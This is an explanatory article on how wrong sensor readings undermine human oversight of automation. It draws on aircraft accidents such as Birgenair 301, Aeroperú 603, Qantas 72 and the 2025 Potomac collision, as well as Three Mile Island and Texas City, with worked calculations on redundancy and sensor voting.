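# Human oversight of automated systems when the sensor data is wrong

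## How human oversight depends on readings

In human oversight of an automated system, a person watches a machine at work and can correct or stop it. Pilots do this for autopilots, operators for power plants, duty officers for missile-warning computers, and software developers for AI agents that write code. Most of them see what they are responsible for only through numbers, lights and messages produced by sensors and computers, and the machine often works from the same data. If that data is wrong, the person and the machine can both make mistakes at the same time.

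On February 6, 1996, a Birgenair Boeing 757 took off from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic. Something, most likely a wasp's nest, had blocked the captain's pitot tube, which measures airspeed. As the aircraft climbed, the captain's display showed its speed rising. The autopilot relied on the same tube, so it raised the nose to reduce speed, even though the aircraft was already slowing. The first officer had a separate, working tube, and reported 200 knots and falling at about the time the captain's display showed 327. The captain decided that both displays were wrong. About five minutes after takeoff, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident summary, *Boeing 757-200*, the Dominican investigators concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to act on a warning that the aircraft was about to lose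 lift. Investigators also believed that only the captain's display was wrong, and that handing control to the first officer might have prevented the accident.

A *reviewer* is the person who supervises an automated system and can correct or stop it, as the captain could here. A *reading* is a value or message that the reviewer sees or the automation uses. The *signal chain* is the probe, wiring, computer and display that connect the physical quantity to the reading. *Your lying virtual eyes*, a post about engineering failures on the blog Surfing Complexity, cites the safety researcher Richard Cook's observation that people who run software only ever deal with representations of it, and points out that automation is limited in the same way. The autopilot had no better access to the aircraft's true speed than the captain did.

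A fault in the signal chain is *flagged* if the system detects and reports it, and *silent* if it produces a wrong reading that passes as valid with no warning. Birgenair's fault counts as silent because, although two messages about other systems appeared ("RUDDER RATIO" and "MACH AIRSPEED TRIM"), no alert indicated that an airspeed reading was wrong. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, later raised the missing alert as a concern. Crews can also take the absence of a flag as a sign that an instrument is working. In another 757 incident that the NTSB described, the pilots suspected that a computer fault was causing the captain's odd airspeed readings, but they decided against switching him to the alternate source because no failure flag had appeared on his indicator.

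That alternate is useful only if it is an *independent source*, meaning its information does not pass through the signal chain in doubt. Birgenair's cockpit had two such sources for airspeed, the first officer's display and a standby display, each with its own pressure supply. The pilots agreed that the standby was correct but apparently never flew by it. Separate sensors also stop helping in a *common-cause failure*, when one event makes several of them wrong together. On Air France 447 in 2009, all three airspeed indications failed, apparently because ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes.

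### Airspeed, angle of attack and the autopilot

Airspeed is speed relative to the air, and an airliner works it out from two pressures. Static pressure is the ordinary pressure of the surrounding air, which small ports in the side of the fuselage pick up. Forward motion adds dynamic pressure. The pitot tube, open at the front, receives both at once, and the instrument subtracts:

dynamic pressure = pitot pressure − static pressure

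An airspeed indicator shows a higher speed when the difference between the pressure in the pitot tube and the static pressure is larger. The FAA's *Flight Instruments*, a handbook chapter for pilots, explains what happens when the tube clogs. If its small drain hole stays open, the pressure inside leaks away and the reading drops to zero, which a pilot has a fair chance of noticing. If the drain hole clogs too, the tube holds its last pressure. In level flight, the indicated speed then stays the same whether the aircraft speeds up or slows down. In a climb, static pressure falls and the indicated speed rises, so the indicator is in effect responding to altitude instead of speed. This is how the Birgenair captain's indicator, which had not worked on the runway, seemed to recover in the air, where he said "It began to operate" about 22 seconds after liftoff.

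The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical angle. Beyond that, as the FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* explains, the airflow separates from the top of the wing, lift falls and drag rises. This is a stall, and the aircraft can drop abruptly unless the pilot reduces the angle. One common sensor is a small vane on the outside of the fuselage that turns freely in the airstream. According to *A Review of Angle-of-Attack Display Research From 1958–2014* (Campbell, 2019), an electrical component measures how far the vane has turned, and an air data computer corrects the result for known errors. Airliners rarely show pilots the angle itself and instead give them a stall warning, often with a "stick shaker" that rattles the control column.

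Readings can depend on one another in ways the display does not show. The Boeing 737 uses angle-of-attack data to calculate other flight information, and Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) acknowledges that one bad vane can corrupt the pilots' airspeed and altitude readings as well as the flight controls. A bad vane contributed to both 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Campbell notes that stall warnings on most commercial aircraft also depend on airspeed or Mach number, so a pitot failure can make them erratic. The 757's stall warning did not depend on the airspeed system, and the warning that Birgenair's crew received was true. Investigators thought the crew did not know this.

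Boeing's new 737-10 uses five software monitors to detect vane faults that would otherwise give pilots no warning. The monitors check whether a vane is behaving as it should at a given moment. For instance, its reading should swing briefly to a high value as the nose lifts at takeoff, then settle near zero once speed builds up. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks or replaces its data and shows the pilots "AOA FAIL". Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records for vane failures and are confident that the monitors would have caught every one they found. This is good evidence about known kinds of failure, but the search would have missed any fault that left no recognizable trace in the records.

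An autopilot takes a goal from the pilot, such as a heading, altitude or speed, works out the control movements needed, and moves the control surfaces with motors. It gets airspeed and altitude from the air data computer. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control* tells pilots to keep monitoring the autopilot, compare displays, and be ready to fly by hand. In the mode that Birgenair's captain selected, engine thrust stayed fixed and the autopilot controlled speed with the nose, raising it to slow down and lowering it to speed up. Because the tube was blocked, the airspeed reading kept rising as the aircraft climbed, even with the nose raised. The autopilot was working correctly, but it responded to the false reading by raising the nose further.

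Pilots can sometimes feel that something is wrong, but bodily sensation is a poor backup for instruments. The FAA (2022) describes autopilot failures that roll an aircraft so slowly that the crew can barely perceive it. These failures are hard to detect without a view outside or close attention to the instruments. Birgenair's crew were flying at night, when there is less to see outside.

### Why a person is there, and what automation does to that person

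The usual reason for adding a person to an automated system is to reduce risk. A human may catch what the machine gets wrong, particularly in unusual cases its designers did not foresee. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat risk reduction as the main objective of oversight. They find the same aim in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. People are also included because some tasks cost too much to automate and because the public will not accept certain dangerous systems without a human involved.

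*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is still the classic account of what goes wrong when people oversee automated systems. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when things go wrong. But manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. A takeover also usually requires more skill than normal running, because something is already wrong with the process.

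Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need automatic alarms, but she asks who notices when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators must also judge whether the computer's decisions are right, which she calls "an impossible task" because the plant installed the computer to decide better or faster than they can. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she concludes that automatic systems "should fail obviously."

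Her paper argues from other people's studies and gives no figure for how often supervision fails. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reassessed her argument using case studies from three fields and found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, citing early evidence that prolonged use of AI wears down the skills needed to check it. However, Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators caught automated errors, and to training with deliberate system errors that can make people better at catching them.

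### The arithmetic of a shared sensor

Training, practice and better alarms can help a reviewer catch a larger share of visible errors. They help much less with errors that look correct on the display. A small calculation with illustrative figures shows how much this matters.

Suppose the automation makes 100 wrong decisions per million even when its data is good. Suppose also that the sensor gives a false reading with no sign of a fault 10 times per million decisions, and that each false reading causes a wrong decision. The reviewer catches 95% of the errors visible in the data they have.

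If the reviewer has an independent source, both kinds of error are visible. Of 110 errors per million, 5% get through:

(100 + 10) × 0.05 = 5.5

If the reviewer sees only the automation's own sensor, the sensor faults are invisible. The decision fits the reading, and the reading is false. All 10 get through, along with 5% of the automation's own errors:

(100 × 0.05) + 10 = 15

Two thirds of the errors that get through are now sensor faults, although these made up only one eleventh of the errors at the start. Varying the reviewer's skill gives the following:

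| Share of visible errors caught | Errors per million, independent source | Errors per million, shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 110 |
| 50% | 55 | 60 |
| 95% | 5.5 | 15 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 |

A better reviewer cannot bring the last column below 10. With a mediocre reviewer, the shared sensor makes little difference because most errors get through anyway. It makes more difference as the reviewer's skill increases, so an organization that has trained its people well has the most to gain from a second source. Better automation cannot bring the column below 10 either. If the automation erred only 10 times per million, a 95% reviewer would let through 1 error per million with an independent source and 10.5 without one.

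The model overstates the benefit of an independent source because it assumes that the reviewer always consults it and that the two sources are never wrong at the same time, although a common cause could make both fail. A reviewer who consults the second source for only half of the sensor faults lets through about 10 errors per million instead of 5.5. Birgenair's crew had independent instruments but ended up no better off than a reviewer with only the shared sensor. The 95% figure is probably also too high, given what Bainbridge reports about attention, and it may not be the same for both kinds of error. None of these caveats reduces the minimum number of errors that a reviewer with only the shared sensor will let through.

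### What a false reading takes away

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. The person must have the power to make a relevant difference, enough knowledge of the situation, the self-control to follow through, and the intention to do the job properly. They warn that time pressure can undermine knowledge and, in extreme cases, the power to act. If the operator is alert and means well, effective oversight depends on power, knowledge and time.

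A false reading leaves people able to intervene but deprives them of knowledge they need, and acting without that knowledge is dangerous. Birgenair's pilots could have disconnected the autopilot, changed the captain's air data source or handed over control at any point. But an overspeed warning generated from the false airspeed called for slowing down, the opposite of what a nearly stalled aircraft needs. A flagged fault also deprives the reviewer of information, but they know which reading to stop using. If the fault is silent, they may keep trusting the reading. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human overseeing AI must likewise be able to "independently see into the loop."

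Operators can rebuild their knowledge of the system from other instruments, but this takes time. On the Birgenair flight, the overspeed warning sounded one minute after the captain engaged the autopilot, and the stall warning followed 24 seconds later. Bainbridge observed that operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, and that anyone who has to act quickly does so on minimal information. Congress instructed the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, which the FAA did in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft manufacturers. Response time is hard to estimate for a silent fault because nothing in the cockpit shows when the pilot should start responding.

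## Tracing each reading back to what is measured

To make oversight withstand bad data, designers should first write down, for every reading the reviewer relies on, what the instrument physically measures, what the system infers from it, and how the reading behaves when part of the signal chain fails. Most readings are inferences. An altimeter measures air pressure and converts it to altitude. A tank gauge may measure the upward push of liquid on a metal cylinder, and a light on a panel may show only that a circuit has power. Each inference depends on conditions that the display does not show, such as the density of the liquid or whether the small hole in the fuselage that connects the altimeter to the outside air is clear.

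How a reading fails is the hardest entry to fill in, because a fault can look different at the two ends of the chain. On the Birgenair flight, a constant pressure in the tube appeared as a rising speed on the display. The record should therefore describe each fault as it appears on the display. Six types cover most cases:

| Fault | What the reading does | How it looks to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
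| Stuck | Holds one value while the real quantity changes | Like steady conditions |
| Offset | Stays wrong by a roughly constant amount | Normal, since it moves in the right direction at the right time |
| Drifting | Moves slowly away from the true value | Like a real trend |
| Spiking | Jumps to a false value and back | Odd, if the display shows the jump at all |
| Mislabelled | Correctly shows something other than what the label names | Normal, until the two quantities differ |
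| Missing | Shows nothing, or zero | Obvious, unless blank or zero is also a normal state |

A reviewer watching for strange numbers has a fair chance of catching spikes and missing values, but the other four types look like ordinary operation. Noticing a fault is also not always enough to prevent an accident. On Qantas 72 in 2008, brief spikes in angle-of-attack data led the flight computers to push the nose down before the pilots could intervene. When ice disrupted the airspeed readings on Air France 447, the crew quickly noticed but still lost control.

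### A blocked pitot tube in numbers

Leaving aside the compression of the air, which matters little at low speed, an airspeed indicator converts the pressure difference into a speed as follows:

speed = √(2 × pressure difference ÷ air density)

The indicator assumes the density of air at sea level, 1.225 kilograms per cubic meter. At 250 knots near sea level, the pressure difference is about 10,100 pascals. Suppose the tube and its drain hole both clog at that moment and trap the total pressure inside. The aircraft then climbs 1,000 feet at the same true speed. The static pressure outside falls by about 3,600 pascals while the trapped pressure stays the same, so the difference grows:

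10,100 + 3,600 = 13,700 pascals

250 × √(13,700 ÷ 10,100) ≈ 290 knots

A working indicator would show about 246 knots, slightly less than before because the air is thinner. At a climb rate of 2,500 feet per minute, the false 40-knot gain takes 24 seconds, so a pilot could easily mistake it for normal acceleration. Climbing another 1,000 feet raises the reading into the 320s. In a descent the reading falls, regardless of engine thrust.

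If the tube clogs before takeoff, it holds the air pressure of the airport, so the indicator stays at zero until the aircraft climbs.

### Birgenair 301: a dead indicator that seemed to recover

The Birgenair 757 had been on the ground at Puerto Plata for about 20 days. Investigators believe that maintenance staff left the pitot tubes uncovered for at least part of that time. The airline also returned the aircraft to service without the pressure system check that the manufacturer recommended. The *Final Aviation Accident Report Birgenair Flight ALW-301*, from the Dominican accident investigation board (JIAA), records that nobody could confirm the suspected insect nest because the wreckage stayed on the seabed.

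The crew had a clear sign of trouble on the runway. At 80 knots, the first officer called out the speed, a routine callout that gives both pilots a chance to check their indicators. The captain answered "Checked," and two seconds later said, "My airspeed indicator's not working." The aircraft needed only 2,280 feet to stop from that speed, on a runway about 10,100 feet long. Standard procedure was to abandon the takeoff, but the captain asked the first officer to read out the speeds and continued. At this stage, the captain's indicator showed no reading. Investigators believed that when it began to show a speed in the air, the crew thought the problem was over.

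Altitude alone is enough to reproduce what the captain saw. The last column below shows what an indicator would display if its tube held sea-level pressure. The values come from the standard model of the atmosphere and the full airspeed formula, which accounts for the compression of air.

| Altitude (feet) | Captain's airspeed in the flight data (knots) | Airspeed calculated from altitude alone (knots) |
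|---|---|---|
| 576 | about 120 | 113 |
| 4,300 | 300 | 295 |
| 5,344 | 327 | 324 |
| 6,688 | 352 | 357 |

The two columns agree to within 7 knots, although the calculation does not use the aircraft's real speed. The match is worse near the top of the climb, where the recorder shows 349 knots at 7,040 feet and the formula gives 365. According to JIAA, Boeing's calculations also fit the recording, and a simulator with a blocked tube produced the overspeed and stall warnings in a similar pattern.

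One computer on board had detected that the two pilots' airspeeds disagreed. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) on the accident, it displayed the "RUDDER RATIO" and "MACH/SPD TRIM" messages if the captain's and first officer's airspeeds differed by 10 knots for 5 seconds. The manual told pilots to avoid abrupt rudder movements after the first message and to take no action after the second. It did not tell them that the two together meant the airspeeds disagreed. The messages named systems that used airspeed, so a crew who did not know what the pair meant had little reason to connect them with the captain's indicator. "We don't believe them," the captain said. He suggested that oddities were normal in an aircraft that had been standing, and mentioned the elevators.

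The cockpit also had two displays of ground speed, which came from inertial sensors and did not depend on the pitot tubes. When the overspeed warning sounded, ground speed was 199 knots and the captain's airspeed indicator showed about 352. Wind can make the two differ, but a gap that large would have needed a headwind of well over 150 knots. None of the pilots mentioned the ground speed, and they silenced the warning by pulling its circuit breaker.

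JIAA treated the blocked tube as secondary to the crew's handling of the stall, and there is good evidence that recovery was possible. Investigators recovered in a simulator, and Boeing engineers had recovered from a similar situation during test flights. But those pilots did not have to work out which instrument was wrong while two warnings contradicted each other. The board also listed the missing airspeed alert and the gaps in the manual as additional factors, and a designer can correct both before a flight.

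### Aeroperú 603: one strip of tape, two opposite errors

Eight months later, on October 2, 1996, an Aeroperú 757 crashed into the Pacific off Lima, killing all 70 people aboard. Maintenance workers had covered the static ports with masking tape before polishing the aircraft, and the tape was still on three ports on the left side when searchers recovered that part of the wreckage.

A blocked pitot tube spoils airspeed. Blocked static ports spoil airspeed and altitude together, and the airspeed error goes the other way. If the ports were perfectly sealed at sea level, an aircraft that climbed 1,000 feet while a working indicator would show 250 knots would lose 3,600 pascals from the pressure difference:

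10,100 − 3,600 = 6,500 pascals

250 × √(6,500 ÷ 10,100) ≈ 200 knots

The altimeter would not move, and the airspeed would reach zero a little below 3,000 feet. Tape leaks, however, so the trapped pressure slowly follows the pressure outside. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) on this accident explains that a partial blockage makes both readings lag, so they are too low in a climb and too high in a descent. A crew that correctly worked out in the climb that their airspeed was reading low would have been wrong to assume the same in the descent.

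The cockpit recording fits this pattern. Seconds after takeoff, the copilot said all the altimeters were stuck, and about five minutes into the flight he reported that every airspeed indicator showed zero. During the descent, the captain's airspeed reading rose above 350 knots and set off the overspeed warning, while the copilot's fell until the stall warning sounded. When the aircraft hit the sea, the captain's instruments showed about 9,500 feet and 450 knots.

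The pilots tried to check their altitude by repeatedly asking the air traffic controller for it, and his figure matched theirs. James Albright, who writes case studies of aviation accidents, points out that the controller's figure came from the aircraft's own transponder, which was sending the false altitude to the ground. About 40 seconds before the first impact, the controller told them they were at 9,700 feet. His figure for ground speed came from radar tracking and was sound. At one point he gave 220 knots when the crew's indicators showed 370. The altitude he gave therefore depended on the blocked ports while the speed did not, but nothing in the way he reported them showed the difference.

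The aircraft also carried radio altimeters, which time the reflection of a radio signal from the surface and do not need static ports. *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the accident, notes that the crew did not use them and did not respond to the stall and ground-proximity warnings, which were working correctly. The "Too low terrain" warning made little sense to the pilots because their altimeters and the controller both put them near 10,000 feet. A list of the readings that depended on the static ports would have included the controller's altitude reading, showing that its agreement with the altimeters added no evidence against the warning.

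### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

Late in Birgenair's descent, the first officer told the captain that he was selecting altitude hold. Altitude hold is an autopilot function, and the autopilot had already disconnected, so the selection had no effect. A control room instrument can cause the same confusion between a command and its result.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure from the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open. The valve's indicator light on the control panel was working, but it showed whether the valve's electrical actuator had power, not the valve's position. Power opened the valve, and removing power should have closed it. When the power went off, the light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve was shut.

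Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators had no direct measurement of the water above the reactor core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Normally a high level meant the system had plenty of water. But the valve at the top of the tank was open and steam was forming elsewhere, so the pressurizer stayed full while the reactor lost water. Operators had learned to avoid overfilling this tank, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

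The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, as it would be if the valve were open. But the plant had tolerated a leaking valve there before the accident, and the leak kept the temperature reading high, so the operators were used to high readings and discounted this one. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install direct indications of relief-valve position.

### Texas City: a gauge above its range

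On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a 170-foot distillation tower called a raffinate splitter, which overflowed. The resulting vapor exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 170 others, according to preliminary findings by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reports that a high-level alarm went off at 3:05 a.m. But from 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at 1:20 p.m., the level indicator showed the liquid "falling back toward a normal value." Shortly after 1 p.m., it showed slightly less than 8 feet, while the actual level was about 158 feet.

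The indicator used a displacer, a heavy cylinder that hangs in the liquid. The liquid supports part of the cylinder's weight, and the instrument measures how much. This support increases as the level rises along the cylinder, and the instrument converts it into a level by assuming a density for the liquid. Once the liquid covers the cylinder, a further rise adds no support. Video Highlight's *CSB Safety Video*, a summary of the board's film about the accident, gives the normal level as about 6.5 feet and the upper limit of accurate measurement as 10 feet.

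Above that limit, the reading did not simply stick at its maximum. With the cylinder fully covered, the support depends only on the liquid's density:

upward force = density × volume of the cylinder × gravity

The operators were heating the tower, and hot liquid is less dense. If heating reduces the density by a tenth, the upward force also falls by a tenth, and the instrument shows this as a falling level. The gauge was now roughly measuring density, but its readings were still labelled as level. The error also fitted the operators' expectations, since they knew the level had been high and it now appeared to be returning to normal.

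The instrument was set up wrongly even for its proper range. Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020), in *Texas City Refinery explosion*, note that nobody had calibrated it for the density of this liquid, and that the operators relied on it alone for the level. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The CSB found that the splitter should not have been started, because its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning. The tower also had a history of start-ups with high liquid levels, so it was foreseeable that the level could rise beyond the gauge's range. Comparing the flow in with the flow out would have exposed the problem, since for about three hours the operators added liquid and removed almost none.

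### The Washington helicopter: errors that each passed inspection

An instrument can mislead a reviewer even when no part of it is broken. On January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter's route had a ceiling of 200 feet, but the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) puts the collision at 278 feet. It concludes that the helicopter's crew probably saw an altimeter reading about 100 feet too low and wrongly believed they were below the ceiling.

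A barometric altimeter measures static pressure and converts it to altitude. On this helicopter, the rotor pushed air down past the static ports and raised the pressure there, so the altimeter read too low. Flight-test data from the Army and the manufacturer, Sikorsky, show readings up to 80 feet low in a hover. The error shrinks to about 35 feet at 30 knots and disappears by 120 knots. External fuel tanks, which the accident helicopter carried, increased the error to about 50 feet at speeds above 30 knots.

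To find out how far such errors could add up, investigators had cameras record the altimeters on three similar helicopters in flight. The Army then estimated each error for that day at 100 knots. The totals in the last row are simple sums of its figures:

| Source of the low reading | With external tanks (feet) | Without tanks (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of the instrument | 20 to 45 | 20 to 45 |
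| Airflow around the static ports | 50 | 7 |
| Air warmer than the standard model assumes | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 106 to 131 | 63 to 88 |

Engineers often combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, on the grounds that some will cancel. With the largest figures for the helicopter with tanks, that method gives:

√(45² + 50² + 36²) ≈ 76 feet

Airflow and warm air both pushed the reading down throughout the test flight, so their errors could not cancel and have to be added directly. Assuming that they partly cancel would understate the total error.

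The test figures do not apply exactly to the accident. The temperature correction was for a warm day at 1,000 feet, and the NTSB could not determine the instrument error of the accident helicopter's altimeters. But the altitude in that helicopter's flight recorder, once corrected for local pressure, was also about 100 feet low at the collision. The tests showed that this recorded altitude closely matched the reading on the altimeter in front of the instructor pilot.

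Routine checks could not have found the airflow error because mechanics did them with the rotor stopped, when the error was absent. Before a maintenance test flight, the altimeters had to read within 70 feet of the airfield's known elevation, and once a year mechanics applied simulated pressures to the system. Sikorsky's tests had measured the effect of the tanks, but the Army's manual for this model had no correction for it. In August 2025 the Army told pilots of helicopters with tanks to stay 50 feet below any maximum altitude. That margin covers the airflow error but not the total in the table.

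Staying within the route's altitude limits required more precision than the equipment or the pilots could provide. Army procedures kept helicopters at least 100 feet above the ground, which left 100 feet between that minimum and the route's ceiling, but Army and FAA standards allowed pilots to stray 100 feet either way from their intended altitude. Of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of the route between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 exceeded the maximum altitude at some point. The NTSB treated the altimeters as one of several causes, along with the route's placement near a runway approach and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another.

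A better reading was available in the cockpit from the helicopter's radio altimeters, which measure height above the surface. Over the river, this was practically the same as height above sea level. Brotak (2026), in *Fatal Discrepancy*, says there is no indication that the pilots referred to these altimeters.

The investigation also found that the recorder's "barometric altitude" was in fact pressure altitude, which assumes a standard sea-level pressure instead of the local one. The difference was only about 20 feet that night because the local pressure was close to standard, but in a deep storm it could exceed 800 feet. The helicopter's transponder was switched on, but wrong internal settings prevented it from broadcasting the helicopter's position by ADS-B, a system that lets other aircraft and controllers track it. Investigators found no such broadcasts from the helicopter since the unit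 was installed in April 2023. The NTSB concluded that a working broadcast would not have given the airliner's crew or the controller better information. But the fault went undetected for almost two years because the check after installation missed it and the Army had no recurring test.

### Questions to answer about any reading

A designer should be able to answer the following questions for each reading, and should mark any unanswered one as unknown instead of assuming that the instrument is sound:

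- What does the sensor physically respond to, and what must be true for that to represent the quantity on the label?
- Does the reading show a command, a switch setting or the actual result?
- Over what range does the instrument work, and what will the reviewer see if the real value goes outside it?
- If the sensor freezes, what will the display do while altitude, temperature or other conditions keep changing?
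- Could a dead instrument look the same as a normal one?
- How large can the total error be when every component is within tolerance, and does the operating limit leave room for it?
- Did the last check take place under the conditions in which people use the instrument?
- Which other displays, warnings, recordings and outside reports depend on the same sensor?
- Which separate quantity should change along with this one, and by how much?

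## Combining several sensors

The usual protection against a faulty sensor is to install extra ones, which engineers call *redundancy*. With a single sensor, a silent fault can't be detected from the data because there is no other reading to compare it with. With two, a computer or a reviewer can see that the readings disagree, but not which one is wrong. A cautious design then stops using both and leaves the task to the reviewer. With three, if two sensors agree and the third does not, the computer can identify the third as faulty and the automation can carry on without it. *Voting* is the rule a computer uses to choose or calculate one value from several readings.

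Adding sensors increases the number of faults. If each sensor goes wrong once in 10,000 flights, an aircraft with three sensors has a faulty one on about three flights in 10,000. Extra sensors are useful because they let the system do something about a fault.

### Average, median and majority

An average adds the readings and divides by their number. A median takes the middle reading. A majority rule looks for readings that agree within a set tolerance and discards the rest. Suppose the true airspeed is 250 knots, and the majority rule averages any readings within 5 knots of each other:

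| Three readings (knots) | Average | Median | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 252, 180 | 227 | 250 | 251 |
| 180, 182, 250 | 204 | 182 | 181 |
| 180, 250, 320 | 250 | 250 | None |

One bad sensor pulls the average down by 23 knots but barely affects the median or the majority rule. When two sensors are wrong by a similar amount, all three rules fail, and the majority rule also discards the only correct reading. When two sensors are wrong in opposite directions, the median is still right, and the average is right only because the errors in this example happen to cancel.

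Averaging the readings of several sensors partly cancels small random errors when every sensor is working. Taking the median of three readings is a common way to keep out a single large error, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on Qantas 72.

A system that rejects sensors also needs a tolerance and a time limit. The computer will discard healthy sensors in rough air if the tolerance is too tight, but an offset can go unnoticed for the whole flight if it is too loose. The time limit prevents a brief error from disabling a sensor, though an intermittent fault may never last long enough to exceed it.

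### Why shared causes dominate

Voting among three sensors fails when two of them are wrong together. If faults are independent and each sensor is wrong once in 10,000 flights, the chance for any given pair is one in 10,000 multiplied by itself. There are three possible pairs:

3 × (1 ÷ 10,000)² = 3 in 100 million flights

Now suppose that 5% of faults are common-cause failures, which affect several sensors at once:

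0.05 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 5 in a million flights

Shared causes produce about 170 times as many double failures as coincidence does. The 5% is illustrative, but the conclusion does not depend on it much, because coincidence would produce more double failures only if shared causes accounted for less than 0.03% of faults. The calculation also overstates the risk from coincidence, since two independent faults defeat the vote only if their errors are similar. Sensors that ice up together are much more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

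A designer with money to spend could improve the system in several ways:

| Design | Coincidental failures per million flights | Common-cause failures per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, 5% common-cause | 0.03 | 5 |
| Five sensors, 5% common-cause | 0.00001 | 5 |
| Three sensors, each ten times as reliable | 0.0003 | 0.5 |
| Three sensors, 1% common-cause | 0.03 | 1 |

Adding two more sensors of the same kind to a set of three barely helps, because whatever affects the first three will probably affect the new ones too. Better sensors help, but making the existing ones less alike may be cheaper.

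Sensors that share a type, position, supplier, software or maintenance can fail together. Whatever clogs one pitot tube can clog others of the same type, while a sensor that works on a different principle may be unaffected. Sensors close together meet the same disturbed air. During a test flight of an Airbus A340 in 1991, two angle-of-attack vanes on one side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct vane on the other side. Parts from one supplier may share a design weakness or come from the same bad batch, and computers running the same program will make the same mistake when they receive the same data.

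A maintenance error can affect several sensors at once, and this risk is easy to overlook because it does not appear on a wiring diagram. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, in 2008, water entered its angle-of-attack sensors while workers rinsed the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the water froze three days later, and two vanes stopped moving shortly after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet. An operator can reduce this risk by having different people service duplicate sensors on different days.

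Making sensors less alike also makes their readings differ more when all of them are working. Vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage give different readings when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, and different types of sensor have different delays and errors. The designer then has to allow a wider tolerance between readings, which lets larger faults go undetected.

### Qantas 72: a single faulty unit gets past the vote

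On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It had three air data inertial reference units, which process measurements such as airspeed, angle of attack and attitude. Three flight control computers compared the units' values 25 times a second. If one unit's angle of attack differed from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight without alerting the pilots.

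The computers then used the median for most measurements, but not for angle of attack. Vane 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right, where both could be wrong in the same way. After the 1991 test flight, Airbus had redesigned the calculation to deal with this. The computers used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and limited how fast that average could change. If either vane moved too far from the median of all three, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Airbus considered this the longest the computers could safely rely on an old value while the aircraft was maneuvering.

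When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted one new sample, the average of vanes 1 and 2, without checking it against vane 3 or limiting the size of the change.

About two minutes before the dive, one unit began to send brief false values. The ATSB found that it was probably attaching the number for one measurement to the label for another. Airbus's simulations reproduced what happened next:

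1. A first spike in the angle from vane 1 caused the computers to hold the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended in less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers averaged it with the correct reading from vane 2:

(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 26 degrees

4. An angle of 26 degrees would mean a severe stall. Two automatic protections responded, one moving the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees and the other by 6. Together they pushed the nose down.

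The median at that moment would have been close to 2.3 degrees, so a plain median would have prevented this dive. But it could not have solved the problem Airbus found in 1991, that two vanes could be wrong together and supply the median. The redesign protected against that problem but remained vulnerable to a single unit producing wrong data twice.

The aircraft descended 650 feet. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on its pitch. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, including many of the 60 or more passengers seated with their belts unfastened. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

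A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first. By then, an internal check had taken the first flight control computer out of control, and a second computer had replaced it. The second computer used the same method on the same data, so the fault remained.

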